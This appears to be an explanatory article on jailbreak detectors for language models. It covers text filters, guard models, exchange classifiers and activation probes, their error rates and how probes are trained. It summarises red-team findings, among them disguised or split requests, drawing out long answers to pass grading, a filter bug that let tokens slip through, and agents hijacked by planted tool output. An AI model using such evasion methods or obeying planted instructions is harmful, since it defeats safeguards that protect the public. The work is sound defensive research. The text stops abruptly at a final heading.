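# Combining text-based jailbreak detectors with activation probes

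## What jailbreak detectors do and how their errors are counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers run separate classifiers, called jailbreak detectors, alongside the model to catch such attempts. Some detectors use the text of the conversation as input, while others, called activation probes, use the numbers the model computes internally as it processes that text. Because the two kinds use different inputs, they may make different mistakes, and some developers now combine them.

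MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a list of attack techniques, uses a wider definition that includes changes to the model's weights. Users who reach the model only through a chat window or an API cannot make such changes, and the detectors described here guard against what those users can do with prompts. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. An untrained person attempting a long chemical process needs many correct answers in a row and cannot check them, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use.

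Refusal training alone does not stop these attacks. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at questions about chemical weapons, using only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attempts succeeded when refusal training was the only defence, and fewer than 5% succeeded when text detectors checked the prompts and replies. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, likewise write that Google DeepMind works on detectors because current methods of training a model to reject harmful requests are not robust enough. A separate detector is also easier to change. Sharma and colleagues generate their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so they can extend the list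 and retrain the detector when a new threat appears.

### Two kinds of detector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text detector is a classifier that receives only the tokens of the prompt, the reply or both. Many text detectors are guard models, which are language models trained to judge text against a safety policy. An exchange classifier is a text detector that judges the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing, so it can stop a reply partway through. Text detectors work with any model because they don't need access to its internals. However, Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second language model about as capable as the first could double the cost of every conversation.

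An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that turns activations from one or more of a model's layers into a score for harmfulness. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token, which the model normally uses to choose its next word. Since the model has already computed them, the probe adds very little computation. However, it needs access to the inside of the model, and it is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on.

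*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, in principle, a probe has no information that the complete text lacks. A fixed model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so an ideal detector with the complete text could do at least as well as any detector with the activations. A probe can still help in practice because real text detectors have limited size and training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the company's probe appeared to pick up signals that its text classifier did not, and vice versa.

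### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Both kinds of detector produce a raw score called a logit, which can be any real number. The detector usually converts a logit *z* into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every exchange that scores above it.

A detector's miss rate is the share of jailbreaks that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false alarms. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity tasks, gives results for one text detector at two thresholds, on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written to resemble them. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of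 the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. The lower threshold therefore caught about 130 more harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 20 more harmless ones. The test had nearly ten harmful requests for every harmless one, but in ordinary use harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so the lower threshold would add many more false alarms for each extra jailbreak it caught.

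Developers ultimately care about harm, so they measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the safeguards and draw a harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector did not flag it and a grading model judged the reply harmful. The rate therefore cannot exceed the share of attacks that the detector misses, and it is often lower because the protected model refuses some of those attacks.

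The figure depends heavily on the attempts and the grading. Sharma and colleagues ran a second test on a sample of prompts written by paid testers. Only about 14% of these attempts succeeded against a model with refusal training, compared with 86% in the chemical weapons test, probably because the testers had reworded their questions so much to avoid the detectors that many no longer asked for anything very harmful. Even against a model with no refusal training, only about 16% succeeded. Adding a detector on the prompts brought the rate to 2%, and adding another on the replies brought it to 0.5%. The grading also has weaknesses. In the same project, a reply counted as harmful if it contained at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and some testers reached that threshold by drawing out very long answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026)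 count an attack as stopped if the detector flags the reply at any point, even near the end of a harmful one, and they note that this may understate the success rate.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

One common summary does without a threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. If S₊ is the score of the harmful item and S₋ that of the harmless one, then

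AUROC = Pr(S₊ > S₋) + ½ Pr(S₊ = S₋).

AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for probes that look for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Medium-sized language models score about the same on this task.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 8% of harmless exchanges score above every jailbreak, and the other 92% score below every jailbreak. The AUROC is 0.92. But if the developer can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless exchanges, the threshold has to fall within that top 8%, above every jailbreak, so the detector catches none of them.

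Gao found something close to this with real data. A probe predicted whether a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with the threshold set in advance to allow false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The test involved hijacked agents rather than jailbreaks, and 38 cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required beforehand, so the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does.

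Gao also counted false alarms per case, with ten attempts in each, which is stricter than counting them per attempt. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same arithmetic applies to a chat detector that checks a long conversation at every turn. A report of a false-alarm rate therefore needs to state whether it is per message, per conversation or per user.

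Miss rates can also mislead on their own, because any detector can miss nothing by flagging everything. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues withstood an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks without yielding a universal jailbreak, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so no company could have run it as a product. Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure how many attacks each detector stops. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and then compared attack success rates. For their later system, Sharma and colleagues searched pairs of thresholds, one for prompts and one for replies, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed under set limits.

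Kramár and colleagues instead assign a weight to each type of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, while one on a harmless question that looks like an attack counts two fifths as much as a miss.

A detector's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on the type of harmless traffic, so it makes sense to measure each type separately and describe it when reporting the rate. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text detector for cyberattack requests, flagged 0.3% of short everyday prompts but 14% of harmless questions about computer security.

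A difference in detection rates between two detectors is more informative when their false-alarm rates are similar. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared an activation-based classifier, which had a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, which had a rate of 3.0%. The activation-based classifier caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 28.9%. On openly harmful requests in ordinary conversation, Llama Guard caught more, at 97.4% compared with 64.7%. The small difference in false-alarm rates could not alone explain either gap.

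### Why false alarms dominate when attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when few exchanges are attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are jailbreaks and the rest are harmless. A text detector misses 20% of the jailbreaks and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless exchanges.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
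| Jailbreaks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 80 jailbreaks and flags 9,999 harmless exchanges, about 125 false alarms for each jailbreak it catches. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80/10,079, or 0.8%. In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are jailbreaks, *c* the share of jailbreaks caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

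precision = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*).

Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more jailbreaks does. If the detector caught all 100 jailbreaks, precision would rise only to 1%. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the same detector would flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges, and precision would be 7.4%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

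*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson, who made it in 2000 about programs that detect intruders in computer systems. The problem tends not to show up in testing because test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

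Nobody has a reliable count of the jailbreaks in a real service's traffic, because nobody labels all of it. A developer can, however, measure the share of all exchanges that the system flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system, which combines a probe with a text classifier, on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million. Even if every flag was wrong, the system raised about a twentieth as many false alarms as the invented detector above.

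### When two detectors judge the same exchange

Now let an activation probe judge each exchange as well. Every exchange ends in one of four outcomes.

| Text detector | Probe | If the exchange is a jailbreak | If the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Both catch it | Both raise a false alarm |
| Flags | Does not flag | The probe misses it | The text detector raises a false alarm |
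| Does not flag | Flags | The text detector misses it | The probe raises a false alarm |
| Does not flag | Does not flag | Both miss it | Both are right |

When the detectors agree, the developer would naturally block the exchange if both flag it and allow it if neither does, though both can be wrong. In the two middle rows the detectors disagree, so one of them is wrong, but the developer doesn't know which. Blocking on a single flag would stop any of the 20 missed jailbreaks that the probe catches, but it would add the probe's false alarms to the existing 9,999. Blocking only when both flag would spare every harmless exchange that the probe clears, but it would let through any of the 80 caught jailbreaks that the probe misses. The developer could also send disputed exchanges to a slower, more accurate judge, or look at how confident each detector was. The best choice depends on how often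 both detectors are wrong on the same exchanges, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

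## Detectors that read only text: how they work and where they fail

Which jailbreaks a text detector can catch depends on how much of the conversation it has when it gives a verdict.

### Prompt filters and reply filters

A prompt filter classifies the user's prompt before the protected model starts to answer. If it flags the prompt, the model writes nothing harmful and the developer saves the cost of a reply. However, the filter has to classify the prompt without access to the model's response.

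Sharma and colleagues built their prompt filter by fine-tuning a language model. They place the whole prompt inside a template that describes the classification task, and the model predicts the verdict as its next token. They also trained it to block prompts that ask for replies nobody could interpret without the prompt, because a filter that receives only the reply would miss such cases.

A reply filter receives only the protected model's answer. A filter that waits for the full answer makes the user wait too, so Sharma and colleagues built one that produces a score after every token and stops the reply once the score passes the threshold. Each reply in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, and the filter learns to predict that label from the part written so far. In one version, the score after token *t* is the highest probability up to that point:

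*p*ₜ = max σ(*z*ₛ) over all *s* ≤ *t*,

where *z*ₛ is the logit after token *s* and σ is the formula that turns a logit into a probability. This score can never fall, which matches how the system works, since nothing the model would have written later can undo a decision to stop.

Together, the two filters increased the computation needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. The filters also depend on the software around them. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the reply filter flagged the answer.

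### Guard models

Developers who don't want to train their own filters can use a published guard model, such as Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A guard model receives a prompt, or a prompt and a finished reply, and predicts a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" as its next token. Its score is

*z* = log P(unsafe) − log P(safe),

which is positive when "unsafe" is the likelier verdict. Many guard models can also name the type of harm.

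The cost depends mostly on the size of the model and whether it reasons before answering. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, timed several detectors on 417 attack conversations. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per conversation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a detector, took 7.22 seconds and cost about one US cent. (The text of the paper gives some of these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for o3.)

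Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that training a model to predict a single verdict token encourages shortcuts. If a few words are enough to separate harmful from harmless text in the training data, the model has no reason to learn from the rest. Their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were harmful and how probable if it were harmless:

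*s* = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

The detector flags the text if the score *s* is positive. To estimate each probability, it hides some of the tokens and predicts them from the others, so every part of the text can affect the score. By default it does this three times for each label, so a verdict takes six predictions, compared with one for an ordinary guard model.

### When the protected model understands more than the detector

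A text detector is a separate model from the one it protects, and usually smaller. If the protected model can interpret a disguised request and the detector can't, the detector has no basis for flagging it.

Xin and colleagues tested detectors against ten published attacks on seven models. When an attack that disguises the request was used on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the replies. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 77% of the replies. o3 flagged 97% of both, probably in part because it could reason about what the prompts meant. Only 54% of the attempts produced a harmful answer, so an unflagged reply was not always a miss.

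Checking the reply as well as the prompt helped, but less than the separate rates suggest. Llama Guard left 61% of prompts and 23% of replies unflagged. If its verdicts on the two had been independent, it would have flagged neither in 14% of attempts. The actual figure was 21%, because attempts with unflagged prompts were also more likely to have unflagged replies.

A larger detector would understand more but need more compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in some cases. Suppose the protected model spends time *t* on each token. For some constant ε between 0 and 1, no prompt filter whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε can reliably tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that a particular cryptographic puzzle has no fast solution, and it constructs a model that can answer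 the harmful prompts. It therefore rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that any existing model has this weakness. The result is compatible with Gao's point that the complete text contains all the information in the activations, because Gao's ideal detector has unlimited time.

Real detectors also have trouble with much simpler changes in wording. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on familiar kinds of prompts, where its AUROC was 1.000, and then on 2,248 reworded prompts, where its AUROC fell to 0.811. The reworded prompts included harmful requests in slang, persuasive language or a jailbreak style, and harmless requests that sounded alarming or had the same jailbreak style. Llama Guard caught 39.5% of the harmful ones while flagging about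 4.5% of the harmless ones. A classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs caught 23.9%.

Llama Guard still added some protection. At the same false-alarm rate, the 15 protected models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts, and Llama Guard flagged 19% of those they did not refuse. The 19% figure overstates how much harm it would have prevented, because most of the unrefused prompts did not lead to harmful help. In a sample of 135 replies that the automatic check had counted as answers, only 13 contained harmful help.

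Long prompts are also difficult for text-only detectors. Lek and colleagues added harmless filler to prompts and moved the harmful part to different positions. Several ordinary guard models did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt, even though its wording stayed the same.

### Exchange classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system, which filtered prompts and replies separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, spread them across a long context, and have the protected model put them together. They could also get the model to write a harmful reply that looked harmless unless read with the prompt.

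Disguises of this kind also make the protected model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. This gap worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first and then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, always with the prompt as context. A request that was scattered through the prompt often becomes recognisable when the model starts to put it together. The classifier reuses its stored computations for the prompt instead of processing the prompt again for every batch. The company's standard prompt filter worked well in this role without special training.

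The company then paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack both systems by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Both systems had thresholds set to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations.

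| | Separate prompt and reply filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

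Testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at about half the rate they did in the separate filters. They took 100 hours to find the one attack on it that worked on all eight questions, compared with an average of 27 hours for each of the four such attacks on the separate filters. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic. It used more compute because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 checked the replies instead of a smaller one.

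Two vulnerabilities are too few to give a precise rate. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, and the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random across the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, whose own refusals may have affected the results. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier tests had shown that classifier strength was the main factor. The results are consistent with the prompt helping the classifier interpret the reply, but they are not strong evidence for the size of the improvement.

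The company later reduced the compute needed by using two exchange classifiers in sequence. A small one checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one for the final decision. This cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the separate filters, although much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. In the next system, an activation probe did the first check instead.

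Giving a detector the prompt can also cause mistakes, because a harmful question may make a safe reply, even a refusal, look harmful. Lek and colleagues tested how often the prompt changed verdicts that should have depended on the reply. It did so in about 30% of cases for WildGuard, a widely used guard model, and for several others, but in only 6% for LLaDA-Guard. Guard models with separate templates for prompts and replies largely avoided the problem.

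### False alarms from alarming words

Harmless questions often contain the same words as harmful ones. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt on the same topic and ran the detectors on both, without adding a jailbreak to either.

| Text detector | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
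| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Detectors flagged some harmless prompts, including a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved and one for a poem about the Holocaust. Prompts about physical harm caused the most false alarms, followed by those about privacy and sexual content.

From the same study's jailbreak tests, Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried, and they name PromptGuard and o3 as the most effective. PromptGuard did flag almost all the attacks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detection rate is no evidence that it can recognise a jailbreak. The finding is more meaningful for o3, although its 14% false-alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic. Most of the attacks were also not designed to get past a filter, so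 the tests provide little evidence of how well the filters would detect attacks by someone who knows a filter is there.

PromptGuard's result may be specific to that test, because *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of only 0.6% for PromptGuard on a different set of harmless prompts. The two studies may also have used different versions of PromptGuard or treated its output categories differently. It labels prompts benign, injection or jailbreak, rather than safe or unsafe.

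Llama Guard's false-positive rate also varies with the prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 everyday instructions (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts (2.2%) from a benchmark for excessive refusals. *GuardrailAgent* gives a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Lek and colleagues found 6.8% for the same model on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

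Their results for several guard models show how hard it is to keep both kinds of error low. The table below gives F1 scores averaged over six benchmarks of prompts and replies. F1 combines precision, *P*, with the share of harmful items caught, *R*, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Guard model | Average F1 | False alarms on PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8% | 6.8% |
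| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1% | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 19.8% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9% | 12.1% |

The existing models with F1 scores above 80% raised false alarms on about a fifth or more of the PHTest prompts. LLaDA-Guard raised fewer and had the highest F1 score, but its lead over WildGuard in F1 was tiny and its own developers ran the comparison. In another test, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian flagged more harmless prompts as the number of suspicious words in them increased, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. This supports the idea that ordinary guard models rely too heavily on individual words.

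Other guard models from 2026 have also reduced these errors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which considers both possible verdicts without writing out its reasoning. The paper reports false alarms on 4% of XSTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words. On WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, LR-Guard missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. These two rates add up to about 12%, compared with 100% for random guessing and the 50% that Mishra and colleagues found for Llama Guard 3 on 600 prompts from the same collection.

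However, scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. Lek and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 score of 88.6% on SafeRLHF, a benchmark of replies, while *RealGuard* (2026) gives it 44.9%. The two papers report almost identical scores for the model on two other benchmarks, so they probably prepared the SafeRLHF data differently.

Good results on prompts also may not carry over to replies. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning a model writes before answering, and on final answers. One of the more balanced models, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. Its F1 score fell as low as 29.9% on final answers and 15.3% on the reasoning.

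## How an activation probe is built and trained

A text detector has to interpret a conversation from its words alone, which can take billions of calculations per token. The protected model already does similar work as it processes the prompt and generates the reply, and a probe takes the resulting activations as input. The simplest design, a linear probe, computes only a weighted sum of these activations for each token.

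### One token through a linear probe

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces thousands of activations for that token. These depend on the token and everything before it, so the activations for a word in the reply also contain information about the prompt. A probe can therefore classify a reply in context, as an exchange classifier does.

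Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compute the probe's logit and probability for token *t* as

*z*ₜ = **w** · **x**ₜ + *b* and *p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ).

Here **x**ₜ is the list of activations for the token, **w** is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. As before, σ turns a logit into a probability. The activations in **x**ₜ can come from one layer or from several layers joined end to end.

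Suppose a token has only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5, 1 and −2, and *b* is −0.5. The logit is 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability is 0.62.

A high score on a single token is weak evidence, so the system keeps a running average of the scores:

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁.

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest token's score has in the average *e*ₜ. The probe flags the exchange when *e*ₜ passes the threshold. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 3 and the average is currently −4. If one token scores 6 and the next scores −4, the average rises to 1 and falls back to −1.5, so the probe does not flag the exchange. If two tokens in a row score 6, the average rises to 1 and then to 3.5, and the probe flags the exchange at the second token. The system needs to store only the current average between tokens.

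### Anthropic's 2025 study of reused activations

The running average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of detectors that reuse the protected model's computations. The study trained several such detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The detectors classified only the prompt.

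To train a probe, the team averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and fitted the weights to these averages. The mean probe scores new prompts the same way, which works badly when the prompt is long. Suppose 50 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt have a logit of 6 and the rest have a logit of −2. The mean is −1.96, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The team's running-average probe instead uses the same weights to score each token, keeps a running average of these scores, and takes its highest value as the score for the prompt. With α at 0.5, as in the study, the running average in this example would reach 5.75 within five harmful tokens.

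A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses the activations of the last token. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant information there, but adds text for the model to process.

The team also tried retraining a copy of the protected model's final layer as a classifier that outputs "harmful" or "not". The classifier shares all the earlier layers with the protected model, and the model that answers users doesn't change.

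For comparison, the team trained smaller language models from the same family to serve as text detectors. They scored every detector by AUROC over only the false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale to give low rates more weight. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that red-teamers had written to attack other models.

| Detector | Assumed extra compute | Performance |
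|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a text detector costing 0.6% |
| Running-average probe | 0.1% | Between text detectors costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the running-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a text detector costing 25% |

Each compute figure is a share of what the protected model itself uses. The figures for the mean probe, the running-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that did equally well on the test prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models handle unfamiliar attacks.

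The running-average probe and the retrained layer also worked well as the first stage of a cascade, reducing the compute used by the strongest classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. But the red-teamers had attacked different models and knew nothing about these detectors, so the study couldn't show how well a probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Training on labels that cover a whole exchange

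Like the reply filter from Sharma and colleagues, a probe that judges an unfinished reply has to score every token but learns from one label per exchange. This is difficult because a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. *Kelp* (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each reply, and that word came at the very start in only 1.25% of samples.

Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise a loss, usually −log *p* for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, where *p* is the probability of harm that the probe assigns. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the activations at each token of the opening are identical in both, so the probe must give both the same *p*. Their combined loss, −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), is lowest when *p* is 0.5, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on harmless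 text.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of *M* = 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅)/16.

Without averaging, one token with an unusually high score could make a harmless exchange look harmful. When the probe is in use, a running average limits this effect in the same way but needs less storage.

They also weighted the loss by a softmax of the averaged logits. A softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting much larger weights. The weight at token *t*, and the loss for the whole exchange, are

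*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ) and *L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ ℓₜ,

where ℓₜ is the ordinary loss at token *t*. The sums start at token 16, where the first full window ends. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team used τ = 1.

The table shows the weights for an invented exchange with four scored positions, the first two in a harmless opening.

| Position | Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if labelled harmful | Loss if labelled harmless |
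|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.6% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.8% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 87.5% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.10 | 2.82 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on the opening add almost nothing to the loss, which totals 0.10. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.63, nearly all from the opening, and training would raise those scores even though they are correct. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at position 4 accounts for most of the loss, which is 2.82, compared with 1.13 with equal weights. A heavy penalty for that high score makes sense because a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

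The weights always add up to 1, so the probe learns even from harmful exchanges it misses completely. If every score is negative, most of the weight goes to the highest score, and training pushes that score up. A larger τ would spread the weight more evenly. At τ = 10, the four weights in the example would range from 17% to 34%.

A text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each exchange with a probability of being harmful. Yes-or-no labels from the original synthetic data worked about as well. The team used only about a quarter of their training exchanges because using more did not improve the probe.

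### What each part of the design contributes

To test these choices, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained different versions of the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They ran each version on roughly 7,000 exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, written by red-teamers whose attempts they had never used for training. Every version refused the usual 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

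Attack success was highest for the probe with neither averaging nor weighting. Adding either one lowered it, and using both lowered it most. The combination also did better than the method from Sharma and colleagues' reply filter, which uses the highest score so far. That method trains the probe only on the highest-scoring token in each exchange, which can make training difficult. A version that introduced the maximum gradually also did worse than the combination.

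The best window was around 16 tokens. Shorter windows gave less protection against stray high scores, while much longer ones also hurt performance.

The probe also did best when it used activations from every layer, with about 1.4% of the attacks succeeding. This version beat the small text classifier from the first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade, and it almost matched the larger one, which the company had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier did.

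Using every layer may not help in other settings. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful text and found that probes using all the layers did about as well as probes using one layer four fifths of the way through the model. When the probes were small neural networks, using every layer made them worse. Activations from more layers contain more information, but they also give the probe more weights to fit. Developers probably need to test the number of layers on their own model and data.

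These tests count a flag at any point in the reply as a success, so they support the training method but don't directly show that the probe scores harmless openings correctly.

### Other ways to learn where harm begins

Some researchers label individual tokens instead. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a detector that reuses the protected model's stored computations and adds small trainable parts to some of its layers. During training, a second model marks where each unsafe reply becomes harmful.

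Labels for individual tokens can be unreliable. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) manually checked an existing set of these labels and found substantial noise. *NExT-Guard* (2026) used human annotations of 300 replies to test two detectors trained on token labels, and both tended to stop a reply before anything harmful had appeared.

Other methods need only whole-reply labels. *TRACE: Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing for Safer Language Generation* describes a small neural network that produces a number *q*ₜ between 0 and 1 for each token and combines these into a total risk:

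*R*ₜ = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₜ).

The total can never fall, and training compares only its final value with the label, so the total may not cross the threshold at the moment the harm begins. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) takes a simpler approach, training its detector, SIREN, on complete texts and then scoring each unfinished reply as if it were complete.

Standard tests make it hard to tell which method locates harm best. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, most of their unsafe replies turn harmful near the start, so a detector could do well just by reacting to the question.

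### How much computation a probe needs

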